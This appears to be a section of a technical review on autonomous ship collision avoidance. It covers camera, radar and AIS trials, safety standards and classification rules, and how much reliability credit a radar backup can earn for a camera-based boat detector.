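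The abstract of the radar and AIS trial gives neither the number of encounters nor a miss rate, but the team released the data, so other researchers could look for periods when the tracker had lost a target. The trial supports using radar and AIS to steer around known test vessels. It had no camera detector, so it cannot show whether radar and AIS would detect what a camera missed.

### Six crossings with cameras alone

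In December 2022, Helgesen, Thyri and colleagues sent the ferry *milliAmpere 2* across a canal in Trondheim six times, guided only by its eight cameras (*Experimental validation of camera-based maritime collision avoidance for autonomous urban passenger ferries*, 2023). The ferry is 8.65 m long, carries 12 passengers and travels at 3 knots. On every crossing, a 6-metre aluminium boat with a satellite receiver moved into its path.

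A neural network drew boxes around boats, and software used the waterline to calculate each boat's range. The tracker reported a boat to the collision-avoidance software once the estimated probability that the boat existed passed 0.9. The ferry kept to a fixed path, so it avoided the boat by slowing down or stopping.

| Crossing | What the boat did | What the ferry did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crossed ahead in mid-canal | Stopped for 15 s when the boat was about 20 m away |
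| 2 | Lay still in the ferry's path, then left | Stopped 30 m away, then stopped again briefly for a false track |
| 3 | Came out from under a bridge less than 50 m away | Stopped at 20 m, then manoeuvred a second time |
| 4 | Crossed ahead early in the crossing | Manoeuvred once |
| 5 | Crossed ahead, turned round and crossed again | Manoeuvred twice |
| 6 | Came out from under the bridge, then turned back towards the ferry near the dock | Avoided the boat |

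The description of crossing 6 repeats several sentences from crossing 5, including the reference to crossing 5's graph, so the number of manoeuvres in crossing 6 is uncertain.

Conditions were hard for the cameras because there was little daylight and snow could stick to the lenses. The ferry's overloaded network also dropped about 40% of the images, which ended some tracks soon after they began. Helgesen and colleagues think the ferry would probably have waited at the dock in crossing 3 if it had already confirmed the boat's track. In crossing 2, the tracker briefly lost the boat, but this did no harm because the ferry had already stopped.

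The ferry's low speed made these errors much less serious. At 3 knots, it takes 13 seconds to cover 20 m, whereas two ships closing at 24 knots cover that distance in less than 2 seconds. A needless stop for a false track also matters little for a slow canal ferry.

The paper gives neither a miss rate nor position errors, although the boat's satellite log could have provided both. Six crossings without a collision are also weak evidence that the system is reliable, because a system that failed on 39% of crossings would still have a 5% chance of completing all six.

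A few months earlier, the same ferry had carried passengers in a three-week public trial, steering by radar and lidar without cameras. The later trial used cameras but took place in a different season and in different traffic, so comparing the two cannot show which boats one set of sensors would have detected and the other missed. Repeating the trial with every sensor recording would show this for the boats it included.

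### Odin and Frigg

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) has the longest record among these research projects. *Warpath ASV* (Larsen, Smestad and Haavardsholm, 2024) describes eight years of work on FFI's two autonomous boats, *Odin* and *Frigg*. In August 2017, *Odin* made an evasive manoeuvre with nobody on board, using a track that combined radar and lidar. In 2018, it met a small boat head-on and turned as the collision regulations require. Later demonstrations included recovering an underwater vehicle and sweeping for mines in formation. The report lists these events but gives no counts of encounters, misses or false alarms.

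Radar and lidar mostly cover different distances on these boats. In coastal waters, the radar detects objects from about 40 m to 1 nautical mile. The lidar has a theoretical range of 240 m, but its chance of detecting an object falls sharply beyond 50 m. For many objects, the two ranges overlap by only about 10 m. The tracker can follow a boat from one sensor's range into the other's, but for most of the approach only one sensor can detect it. In this report's terms, the two channels are largely complementary and only slightly redundant.

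FFI had stopped using cameras by the time of the report because the camera could not timestamp its images automatically and software could not control it precisely enough. Poor detection was not the reason, since even standard neural networks had found boats surprisingly well in 2018. Larsen and colleagues planned to add a new camera in 2024.

They had also switched off AIS. The time of an AIS position was often uncertain by up to 30 seconds, and a vessel at 12 knots travels 185 m in that time. *Odin* and *Frigg* sail about 40 m apart in formation, so an error that large could make tracking worse. Hem and Brekke, by contrast, found that all three of their methods performed better with radar and AIS than with radar alone. Range may explain much of the difference, since an error too large for a vessel 40 m away may be acceptable for one a mile away. Larsen and colleagues still expect AIS to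 help identify vessels, and recommend keeping its tracks mostly separate from the sensors' tracks.

They also found that tracking targets relative to the ship worked clearly better for their boats than using latitude and longitude.

### Japan's move from trials to service

The Nippon Foundation, a Japanese non-profit, launched the MEGURI2040 programme in 2020 to develop autonomous coastal ships. Its trials went well beyond earlier ones such as the shipping company NYK's (2019), in which the crew carried out their usual duties and the route excluded bays.

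On the programme's best-known voyage, in 2022, the 95-metre container ship *Suzaku* sailed 790 km from Tokyo Bay to Ise Bay and back (Nippon Foundation, *5th Demonstration Test of Fully Autonomous Ship Navigation Successfully Completed*, 2022). A shore centre monitored the ship and could take over by remote control. The ship also carried a lookout system from Orca AI that uses deep learning to detect and track other vessels.

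Marine Link's *Autonomous Containership Trialed in Japan* (2022) reports 40 hours of navigation, with full autonomy active 99% of the time. The remaining 1%, or 24 minutes, would be unremarkable if it was a planned handover in a harbour, but important evidence if it was a sudden takeover because the system had missed a fishing boat.

Riviera's *The incident-free, 790-km autonomous voyage set sail from Tokyo Bay* reports 107 automatic avoidance manoeuvres on the outbound voyage alone, or about one every 11 minutes if that voyage took half the total time. The programme director suggested that the ship had avoided 400 to 500 vessels. That figure is close to the roughly 500 ships that pass through Tokyo Bay each day, so it may be an estimate of traffic rather than a count of detections.

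Other trials used larger ships. A 2022 trial used a vessel more than 200 m long with a top speed of 26 knots, according to Marine Link. The 11,413-ton cargo ship *Hokuren Maru No. 2* made three autonomous voyages starting in October 2023. The autonomous system proposed avoidance routes and controlled the steering while the crew continued their normal navigation tasks. Its average "operation rate" was about 96% in the sea area for which it was designed, according to Marine Link's *K Line Conducts 1,000 Mile Autonomous Voyage Trial*.

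An operation rate of 96% would be less impressive if the other 4% came when the system was needed most. If thick fog and dense fishing traffic made up 5% of the voyage, for example, the system could have been off for four fifths of that time and still reached 96%.

All four ships in the programme's second stage have now entered commercial service, as The Nippon Foundation (2026) told IMO delegates in May:

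- *Olympia Dream Seto*, a ferry for up to 500 passengers in the Seto Inland Sea
- *Genbu*, a new 135-metre container ship that links Kobe and Tokyo
- *Hokuren Maru No. 2*, which sails between Hitachi and Kushiro
- *Mikage*, a 749-ton container ship that sails between Kobe and Nagoya

The Nippon Foundation classes the ships as "Level 4", a term borrowed from cars for navigation without human intervention in a designated area and under certain conditions. The ships still carry crews, and the Foundation's *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) presents reducing their workload as a main benefit.

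To pass the government's inspection, each ship had to undergo tests confirming that its sensors, route planner and other components worked. The inspection is stronger evidence than a demonstration voyage because an outside body set the standard. However, the announcement does not specify the number or types of boats the sensors had to detect, or in what weather.

Some recent commercial projects set out to test things other than how well a ship detects small boats. In its Singapore trial, NYK (2026) checked that a ship could send voyage plans, operating data and live video to shore during remote pilotage. Marine Link's *MoU Signed to Verify Emissions Reduction Through AI-Based Voyage Optimization* (2026) describes a project that will measure fuel use and emissions on an Evergreen ship using Samsung's autonomous navigation system.

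### The reported measures compared

A dash means that the accounts discussed above give no figure.

| Trial | Runs or distance | Detection range | Avoidance manoeuvres | Time under autonomy | False or lost tracks | Missed vessels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hem and colleagues, radar and AIS | Several scenarios | — | — | — | — | — |
| Trondheim, cameras | 6 crossings | — | 7 in the first 5 crossings, plus 1 false stop | — | 1 false, at least 1 lost | — |
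| *Odin* and *Frigg*, radar and lidar | — | Radar 40 m to 1 mile, lidar mainly to 50 m | — | — | — | — |
| *Suzaku* | 790 km | — | 107 outbound | 99% | — | — |
| *Hokuren Maru No. 2*, trial | 3 voyages | — | — | 96% | — | — |
| Four ships in service | — | — | — | — | — | — |

Reports on the research trials disclose more about errors, while the commercial trials covered far greater distances. None of the accounts records how many times a person had to intervene because the system missed something.

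### Why a safe voyage does not give a miss rate

Calculating a miss rate requires the number of vessels the system should have detected and the number it missed. A system that detected 450 vessels missed none if 450 were within range, and 10% if 500 were. A count of manoeuvres also leaves out missed vessels, because a ship does not manoeuvre for a vessel it has not detected. The count may also include manoeuvres for false tracks, so a higher count is not necessarily better.

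The absence of a collision is even weaker evidence that the system detects vessels reliably, because most missed vessels would have passed safely anyway. Suppose a ship meets 500 vessels, and one in 20 is on a course that will lead to a collision unless somebody acts. In half of these cases, the other vessel gets out of the way. In the other half, the ship avoids every vessel that the system detects, and an officer, if one is on watch, notices and avoids 95% of those it misses.

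| Share of vessels missed | Number missed | Chance of no collision without an officer | Chance of no collision with an officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 88% | 99% |
| 5% | 25 | 53% | 97% |
| 50% | 250 | 0.2% | 73% |

These figures are invented, but they show how much the value of a safe voyage as evidence about the system depends on whether a watchkeeper was on duty. A system that missed half of all vessels would probably still finish without a collision if a watchkeeper was on duty, but almost certainly would not without one. Trials need watchkeepers for safety, so developers should record what the watchkeepers noticed and did, as well as how the voyage ended.

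AIS can hide misses in the same way. Most large commercial ships transmit AIS, so a ship could avoid them even if its own camera and radar had both missed them. The count of 107 manoeuvres is not broken down by which channel detected each vessel first.

### Weather, traffic and separate results

The trials covered a fairly wide range of conditions, but seldom difficult combinations of them. The Trondheim ferry operated in snow and poor light, but in a sheltered canal with one test boat. *Suzaku* sailed through heavy traffic, much of which probably had AIS. *Hokuren Maru No. 2* had the most demanding route, which the Nippon Foundation describes as known for heavy fishing traffic and thick fog. The Foundation does not say how much fishing traffic or fog the ship met while sailing autonomously, or how well its sensors performed.

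None of the accounts reports camera, radar and fused results separately for the same encounters. Some of the recorded tests described earlier come closer. The Norwegian tracking trials compared combinations of sensors, and Liu and colleagues gave separate position errors for radar, AIS and their fused result on one ferry.

The four ships now in service could provide much better evidence, and Japan's transport ministry plans to analyse data from all of them. Orca AI already offers a platform that lets shore staff review incidents and look for recurring risks (Bylett, 2026, *Orca AI brings a sharper eye to berthing*). To estimate a miss rate, reviewers would also have to examine ordinary stretches of each voyage, because a boat that the system missed may never appear as an incident if it passed safely.

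The officer on watch could press a button on sighting each vessel, before looking at the system's display. Analysts could then check which channels already had a track of that vessel. This would reveal some boats that both the camera and the radar had missed, but not those the officer had missed too. In thick fog, the officer would see few of the small boats on the Kushiro route, so a test there would still need boats carrying satellite receivers.

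## How safety standards and ship rules give credit for a second channel

The trials give no joint miss rate, so a developer may look for a rule that sets how much credit a second channel earns. Two safety standards have such rules: IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general, and ISO 26262, which covers electronics in road vehicles. Neither is specific to ship perception, and both set conditions that a camera and a radar may not meet.

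### Combining elements under IEC 61508

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency stop, SIL 1 allows a failure probability between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 per demand, and each higher level lowers that range by a factor of ten.

Design faults, such as programming mistakes, have their own grade, called systematic capability (SC). It reflects how rigorously the developer worked to avoid such faults. Two elements with the same grade can together count as one grade higher, so two SC 2 elements can support a SIL 3 function. Part 2 of the standard sets these conditions:

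- A design fault in one element must not defeat the safety function unless the other element has a fault too.
- The two elements must be sufficiently independent. The developer has to justify this with a common-cause analysis, which must show that interference between the elements, or between them and their environment, is unlikely enough for the function's SIL.
- The gain is one grade at most, and a developer may use an element this way only once. Adding more SC 2 elements never produces SC 4.

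The rule is cautious because it gives credit for only one level of improvement. Two independent channels that each fail once in 100 demands would both fail once in 10,000, which is two levels better. This comparison is loose because systematic capability is not a probability. For random hardware failures, developers instead calculate the probability that both channels fail, often with the beta factor.

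### Splitting a requirement under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. Below these is QM, which calls only for ordinary quality management. A developer can split one requirement between two elements and develop each to a lower grade:

| Original grade | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| C | B + A, or C + QM |
| B | A + A, or B + QM |
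| A | A + QM |

Part 9 of the standard requires each element to meet the original safety requirement by itself. The elements must also be sufficiently independent, which means that an analysis of dependent failures finds no plausible cause that could make them violate the original requirement together. If the analysis finds such a cause, a safety measure suited to the original grade must control it. The split does not change the targets for random hardware failures. When one element performs the normal function and the other is a safety mechanism that guards it, the safety mechanism should get the higher grade.

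Under the D + QM split, the neural network would need no safety grade, but the other element would have to meet the whole requirement alone, to the full ASIL D. A radar that loses low wooden boats among the waves does not meet a requirement to detect every boat ahead, however well it is built.

Both standards also judge independence by looking for shared causes. Neither limits the measured correlation between the channels' misses, although even a very small correlation can double the joint miss rate. An analyst who lists shared power supplies and clocks but overlooks steep seas could accept two channels as independent when they often miss the same boats.

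These credit rules concern faults, but a radar that loses a boat in heavy clutter may be working within its specification. Rajabally and Wylie, in *Maritime Autonomy and Safety at Sea*, call this kind of problem functional insufficiency and say that conventional safety practice has neglected it. They also point out that IEC 61508 is for simple safety functions and does not deal with machine learning.

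### When one channel may be perfect

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a case where an assessor can multiply two probabilities without assuming that the channels fail independently. The idea came from the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the UK. Its main channel has about 100,000 lines of code and had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. A much simpler hard-wired channel can also shut down the reactor, and it might have no design faults, which nobody could plausibly claim of the main channel.

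Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. "Perfect" means that B will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a given demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. The proof has four steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
2. If B is perfect, this never happens.
3. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A does.
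4. B's perfection is a fixed property that does not change from one demand to the next. A failure of A on one demand therefore does not change the probability that B is imperfect.

This gives

P(system fails) ≤ p_A · p_B

The fourth step does not work for two ordinary channels, because a failure of channel A can make a failure of channel B more likely. The assessor then needs the covariance term from the difficulty models.

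The assessor still has to estimate p_A and p_B, and doubts about the two can be linked. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood the requirements, B's developers may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for faults common to both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ C + p_A · p_B

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a plausible, conservative value for C. That is also the recommended limit for claims about common-cause faults in UK civil nuclear systems.

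Suppose a ship's route planner fails to react to a dangerous radar track in one of 1,000 encounters. A separate monitor slows the ship whenever a track is due to pass within 200 m in the next three minutes. After studying the monitor's design, the assessors judge that there is a 1% chance it contains a dangerous fault. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. Adding C, which is also 1 in 100,000 here, gives 1 in 50,000.

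Direct testing to support that figure would take about 150,000 encounters without a failure. Supporting the planner's rate of 1 in 1,000 takes only about 3,000, and the rest of the evidence comes from analysing the monitor. Further work on the monitor would help little, because even a 0.1% probability of imperfection would only lower the total to about 1 in 91,000.

The product is an average over two possibilities. Leaving C aside, there is a 99% chance that the monitor is perfect and the two never fail together. There is a 1% chance that the monitor is imperfect, and then the system could fail as often as once in 1,000 encounters. Every ship with the same monitor would share the fault.

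The theorem also requires at least one guaranteed safe state, according to *Developing Confidence in Certain Architectures Through Practical Statistical Reasoning*. A shut-down reactor comes closer to meeting this condition than a stopped ship does. Littlewood and Rushby analyse the risk of needless activations separately.

### Why a monitor may qualify and a radar cannot

The monitor in the example only has to compare each track's closest approach with two limits. A developer can write this rule formally and prove that the code follows it for every input. The rule itself may still be wrong, for instance if it leaves out vessels overtaking from astern.

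But the proof covers only tracks, so if the radar has no track on a boat, the monitor can work perfectly and still do nothing. Littlewood and Rushby's assessment covers the whole channel, not only its software. They cite a 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, which involved a poor sensor-filtering algorithm with no diverse backup. If the planner and the monitor use the same track list, missing tracks are a common cause of failure, and C has to include them. For small boats in rough water, C would then be far larger than 1 in 100,000.

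Radar cannot be a possibly perfect channel for detecting small boats, because it is known to miss some. Its probability of imperfection is therefore 1, and the bound becomes p_A × 1 = p_A, which is no better than the other channel alone. The radar may still help a great deal, since the bound assumes that an imperfect channel fails whenever the other one does. But to claim a figure for that benefit, the developer has to measure how often both channels miss the same boat.

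In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the condition to "quasi-perfect", meaning a failure probability so small that it is practically equivalent to perfection. This could help with a nearly faultless monitor, but a radar that regularly loses 10-metre boats is far from quasi-perfect.

### Standards for AI with a conventional backup

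The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, extends IEC 61508 to systems that contain AI. Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, apply it to collision avoidance at sea. It sorts AI technology in two ways:

- The level describes how the system uses the AI. At level A1, AI is part of a safety function and can make decisions automatically. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can still affect it indirectly.
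- The class describes how far existing standards can cover the technology. Class 1 can follow them fully. Class 2, which typically includes learned perception, needs additional methods.

The report describes designs in which a conventional function keeps the AI's output within safe limits, or takes over when software detects a problem. A conventional limit can stop a planner from setting an excessive speed, but it cannot detect that an image labelled "open water" contains a boat. A backup takes over only when there is some sign of trouble, and a camera detector that misses a boat may not give any sign that something is wrong.

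TR 5469 does not set a fixed amount of credit for a non-AI backup. Barker and colleagues stress that it is a technical report, not a formal standard. They want developers to use it to produce evidence for a safety case, which must still include an argument that the whole ship is safe.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) offer templates for such arguments, written for the UK defence laboratory Dstl. One covers a monitor beside a machine-learning component, with separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. The templates also include "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim, such as tests that covered too few situations. For a ship, an obvious defeater would be that the monitor's radar and the camera both miss low boats in steep seas. The developer would have to answer it with evidence.

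### The IMO code for autonomous ships

IMO invited governments to apply its non-mandatory *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* from 1 July 2026. The code applies to cargo ships, so it does not cover the passenger ferries in the earlier examples. Its general aim is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship.

The code addresses common-cause failures more directly than many technical papers on fusion do. Under its chapter on risk assessment, designers should consider both single failures and foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. Protection should come mainly from independent layers, their number proportional to the risk, and the layers should be tested to verify that they work. A separate provision calls for redundant subsystems that maintain a function after a component fails, including when a design fault causes the failure.

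The navigation chapter is much less specific. The system should continuously monitor "all information necessary for safe navigation", but the chapter does not list sensors or require two different ways of detecting a vessel. If the navigation system fails, the crew or operator should be able to run the ship safely by other means. The ship must still meet the existing international rules on navigation equipment and collision avoidance.

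Other chapters are stricter. The means of detecting a fire should be independent of the means of confirming it, and an independent function or a person should be able to supervise the system that monitors the ship's stability. Applying the fire rule to object detection would need care, because requiring agreement between sensors raises the miss rate.

The code therefore gives no numerical reduction for a second channel. It leaves that argument to each ship's risk assessment and does not address the use of diverse sensors to detect other vessels. But its footnotes list IEC 61508 among the possible methods, so a developer could propose that standard's combination rule to the flag state.

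This could change before the code becomes mandatory. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* says work on a framework for gathering experience will start in December 2026. Development of the mandatory version follows in 2028, and that version is expected to be adopted by 1 July 2030 and enter into force on 1 January 2032. Joint misses recorded on ships in service would be useful evidence for it.

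### Classification societies

Classification societies are organisations that set technical rules for ships and inspect them. Rajabally and Wylie compare the guidance of four of them:

| Society and edition | What the guidance considers | Where a second channel could count |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's Register, 2017 | Harm to people if the system fails, in three levels | In arguing that a camera failure would do less harm |
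| Bureau Veritas, 2019 | Frequency of the cause (1 to 7) plus severity of the outcome (1 to 5) | In arguing for a lower frequency |
| American Bureau of Shipping, 2021 | Danger if the function fails, and how closely people supervise it | Mainly through human supervision |
| DNV, 2021 | Navigation, ship systems, remote control and communications, with explicit analysis of human factors | In the case for the navigation system |

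The last column is an interpretation of how a developer might use each scheme. In Rajabally and Wylie's account, none of the four schemes gives a fixed numerical reduction for backing a camera with radar. Lloyd's Register ties the amount of verification to the level, so a lower level would require less evidence, but it gives no specific criteria for choosing between levels. Bureau Veritas lets the flag state decide what risk is acceptable.

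These editions are several years old. Barker and colleagues describe a newer DNV framework called AROS, whose class notations range from remote control to full autonomy. A developer should agree with the classification society on how its current rules treat each sensor before relying on any credit.

### The European risk assessment tool

The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) had DNV develop a risk assessment tool for autonomous ships between 2020 and 2024. According to *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2024), the analyst starts with an unsafe condition, such as a ship that fails to slow down, and ranks the severity of the worst credible outcome. The risk level depends on that severity, how often the ship is exposed to the relevant conditions, and how well other measures would prevent the accident.

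RBAT's standard method ranks the effectiveness of safeguards in words, from "Low" to "Extremely High", because failure probabilities are hard to determine for design faults in control systems. A developer can still get credit for a lower failure probability, case by case, by making a credible argument for it, but RBAT does not fix the size of the reduction.

Its definition of a safeguard requires that neither the event that started the problem nor the action of an earlier safeguard can impair it. A radar alarm could therefore count as protection against a camera miss in fog, but not in a steep sea if the waves that hid the boat from the camera also hid it from the radar.

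The result also depends on how the analyst draws the boundaries. In one of Kvinnesland and colleagues' examples, a single "situation awareness system" handles AIS, charts, radar, lidar and cameras. Radar inside that system is part of the function under analysis, so it would count as internal fault recovery, not as an independent safeguard. A separate radar tracker with its own alarm would be easier to justify as independent.

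A similar test applies to human supervision, where RBAT distinguishes a person who watches continuously from one who waits for the system to alert them. A boat that every sensor misses won't trigger an alert, so only the person who is already watching has a chance of noticing it.

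## Whether radar and AIS justify asking less of the camera detector

No standard or ship rule says how much credit a camera detector earns from having radar behind it, so a developer who wants that credit has to argue for it in the safety case. The argument has five premises:

1. Radar or AIS detects the same hazards as the camera.
2. It detects them in the same conditions.
3. It detects them early enough for the ship to act.
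4. Its misses are independent of the camera's.
5. The fusion software acts on its reports.

If all five conditions hold, the camera detector can miss more objects without making the ship less safe. The conditions hold much better when the object is a container ship than when it is a kayak.

### The same hazards

Suppose the safety case lets the ship overlook at most one object in 1,000 of each type. If the radar's misses are independent of the camera's, the camera may miss

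p_camera = 0.001 / p_radar

The radar miss rates below are assumptions, because none of the trials described earlier measured them.

| Object | Radar misses | Camera may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Large ship | 2% | 5% |
| 10-metre boat in a moderate sea | 20% | 0.5% |
| Kayak | 60% | 0.17% |
| Swimmer | 100% | 0.1% |

Without radar, the camera could miss only 0.1% of any type of vessel. Radar therefore lets it miss 50 times as many large ships but less than twice as many kayaks. The target has to apply to each type separately, because if kayaks made up 1% of encounters, a ship that overlooked one kayak in ten and nothing else would still meet an overall target of 1 in 1,000.

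AIS adds backing only for vessels that transmit. If AIS missed 5% of large ships, and its misses were independent of the radar's, the two together would miss 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1%. They would meet the target even if the camera detected no large ships, but requiring nothing of the camera for these ships would be hard to reconcile with Rule 5, which requires a look-out by sight.

Published failure probabilities are a poor substitute for miss rates, because a radar that rarely breaks down can still miss most kayaks. *Quantitative Risk Assessment of a Periodically Unattended Bridge* (Yildiz, Constapel and colleagues, 2023) lists failure probabilities of 0.1% for radar, 2.8% for AIS and 0.02% for object-detection software in the German B ZERO project, which aims to let a cargo ship sail for up to 8 hours with nobody on the bridge. The software figures rest on preliminary tests and expert opinion,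 and the list does not distinguish between types of object.

A backing sensor may not detect the hazard it was added to cover. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, tested a self-driving golf cart whose lidar was meant to find obstacles in the camera's blind spot. In the laboratory, the lidar either missed such an obstacle or measured its distance poorly, a problem that simulation had not revealed.

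A developer can claim credit for radar and AIS despite their incomplete coverage, but only where that coverage exists. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) recommends analysing each type of sensor separately, which can also identify safety requirements that another type could meet. On a ship, radar could meet the requirement to measure range, while the camera would still have to tell a sailing yacht from a motorboat.

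A lower detection target for container ships may not make the network much easier to build, though, because the same network usually has to detect kayaks too, and may still have to find 99.83% of them.

### The same conditions

An average miss rate can hide the conditions in which radar gives little backing. Suppose the radar misses 0.5% of large ships in nine tenths of encounters and 15.5% in the tenth with the worst weather. The average is still 2%. But to meet the target in all weather, the camera can miss at most 20% of large ships in the better conditions and only 0.65% in the worst, when it probably performs worse too.

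One solution is to claim credit only in conditions that the ship can measure. B ZERO already restricts autonomous navigation to an operating envelope with thresholds for the environment and the state of the ship, according to *Quantitative risk assessment and risk control measure definition* (2025). A ferry could claim radar credit for 10-metre boats only below a certain wave height. Above that height, it would slow down or hand over to a person. This works well for fog and darkness, which hardly affect radar, but less well on a route where the sea is often choppy, because the ferry would often be outside the envelope.

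### Early enough to act

Molloy and McDermid adapted HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry in which analysts use guidewords such as "no", "late" and "intermittent" to look for possible failures. They define a detection as late if it comes later than safe behaviour requires.

The ferry in the earlier example needs about 250 m to stop from 12 knots, so a stationary kayak that its radar first detects at 200 m should count as a miss. Suppose the radar eventually detects 90% of kayaks, but only 40% of all kayaks before they are within 250 m. The correct miss rate is then 60%. A developer who used 10% instead would let the camera miss 1% of kayaks, six times as many as it should.

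The same radar can be good enough if the ferry slows down. From 6 knots, the ferry can stop in about 80 m. If the radar detects 90% of kayaks before they are within that distance, the camera can be allowed to miss 1% of them, assuming the two sensors' misses are independent. A speed limit could therefore be a cheaper way to meet the target than a better detector.

### Independent misses

The allowance for large ships shrinks quickly if the camera tends to miss the same ships as the radar. The table uses the joint-miss formula, with a radar miss rate of 2% and the same target of 1 in 1,000.

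| Correlation between misses | Camera may miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 3.7% |
| 0.05 | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.43% |
| 0.2 | 0.12% |

The allowance never falls below 0.1%, because a camera that good would meet the target alone.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that developers cannot validate that failures are independent, so diverse perception supports only modest confidence. Bloomfield and Fletcher's team also warns against assuming independence. From experiments with conventional software, Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that adding a second, diverse program makes failures 10 to 100 times rarer on average. This is a large benefit, but much smaller than independent failures would give for programs that rarely fail.

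However, the argument for credit does not actually need independence. However closely the misses are related,

P(both miss) = P(radar misses) × P(camera misses, given that the radar misses)

The developer can therefore replace the fourth premise with a weaker one, that the camera misses no more than 5% of the large ships that the radar misses. For kayaks, the limit is 0.17%. This requirement is better than an overall detection rate because it concerns the encounters in which the ship depends on the camera. A detector that finds 99% of large ships overall would not meet this requirement if it missed one in ten of those that heavy rain or a blind sector hides from the radar.

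### Acting on the report

Software can respond badly to a hazard even when a sensor has detected it. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Molloy and McDermid describe how the software repeatedly changed its classification of her and each time discarded its record of her previous movements. It therefore predicted her path poorly, and identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the crash as a failure of fusion.

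A ship's fusion software can also reduce the share of ships that the camera detector may miss. Suppose that when a radar track on a large ship has no matching camera box, the software wrongly discards the track 5% of the time. When the camera misses a large ship, the chance that radar does not help then rises from 2% to 6.9%. For the combined miss rate to stay the same, the camera may miss only 1.4% of large ships instead of 5%.

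Two channels are awkward to combine because there is no majority when they disagree. The golf cart's designers therefore trusted the lidar's distance measurements more and used a stereo camera to check them. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that this does harm only when the camera is right and the lidar is wrong. On a ship that trusts its radar more, the equivalent case is a wooden boat that the camera detects but the radar misses among the waves.

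This premise is probably the easiest to establish, because developers can choose simple fusion logic. A rule that keeps every persistent radar track as a possible hazard, whatever the camera detects, is much easier to verify than a neural network.

### Where the target comes from

The 1 in 1,000 target was an assumption. A real safety case has to derive the target from the consequences of missing an object, and two recent projects take opposite approaches to this.

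Kupjetz, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Structural Durability and System Reliability, starts from the detector's errors and works towards their consequences. The method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events with a table of probabilities for each event, given the events that lead to it. The steps are:

1. Test the camera detector and record a confusion matrix, which counts how often it reports each class for each type of real object.
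2. Use these counts to fill in the probability tables for different objects and conditions, such as visibility and sea state.
3. Link the errors to dangerous states of the ship.
4. Assign each outcome one of the four severity categories in MIL-STD-882E, a US military safety standard.

An analyst can then change an input, such as the quality of the training data, and see how the risk changes.

A simplified example shows how such a network could assess how much credit to give the radar. Suppose 1% of encounters are with kayaks in rough water, the camera misses 30% of these kayaks, and one miss in 20 leads to a collision. That gives 1.5 collisions per 10,000 encounters. Adding a radar that independently misses 60% of the kayaks reduces this to 0.9. If the radar instead misses 90% of the kayaks that the camera misses, the rate falls only to 1.35, a reduction of one tenth.

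Kupjetz leaves systems with several sensors to future work, so the method does not yet determine how much radar can lower the requirements on the camera detector. An extended version would need to model how shared causes, such as sea state and low wooden hulls, contribute to misses by both the camera and the radar.

In *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements*, Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025) derive requirements for a ship's sensors from how the ship behaves. They simulated a ship avoiding another vessel, added random errors to the other vessel's reported position and ran each case 1,000 times.

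In a crossing encounter, the average passing distance fell from 358 m to about 330 m when the errors had a standard deviation of 8 m or more. In a head-on encounter, it fell from 374 m to about 365 m with errors above 15 m. Larger errors also caused more course changes of over 10°, although the collision regulations call for few and obvious manoeuvres. Even without errors, the ship made about seven such changes in the crossing encounter. Løvoll and colleagues attribute these to a probable weakness in the avoidance software.

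An owner who wanted an average passing distance of 340 m in that crossing encounter would have to keep position errors below 8 m. This is stricter than the 30 m error that IMO allows for radar range on short scales, and far stricter than the earlier camera could meet, with its range error of 175 m at 2 km. But the simulation's figures can't be used directly as requirements, because it assumed calm, open water and used simple errors that did not come from real sensors. An average of 340 m could also include a few very close passes.

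The study varied only the accuracy of the reported position, so it does not establish an allowed miss rate. The same approach could produce one if the simulator removed the other vessel from the software's input for longer and longer periods. The developer could then find the latest detection that still leaves room to avoid that vessel, and count any later detection as a miss.

### A lower rate or weaker evidence

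Asking less of the camera detector can mean accepting a lower detection rate, such as 95% of large ships instead of 99.9%. It can also mean accepting weaker evidence that the detector reaches its required rate, such as results from a smaller test. Lowering the required rate does not automatically justify accepting weaker evidence.

The table shows how many independent encounters with large ships a developer needs, without a single failure, to support each claim at 95% confidence.

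| Claim | Encounters |
|---|---|
| Camera misses no more than 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| Camera misses no more than 5% | 59 |
| Radar misses no more than 2% | 149 |
| Camera and radar both miss no more than 0.1% | About 3,000 |

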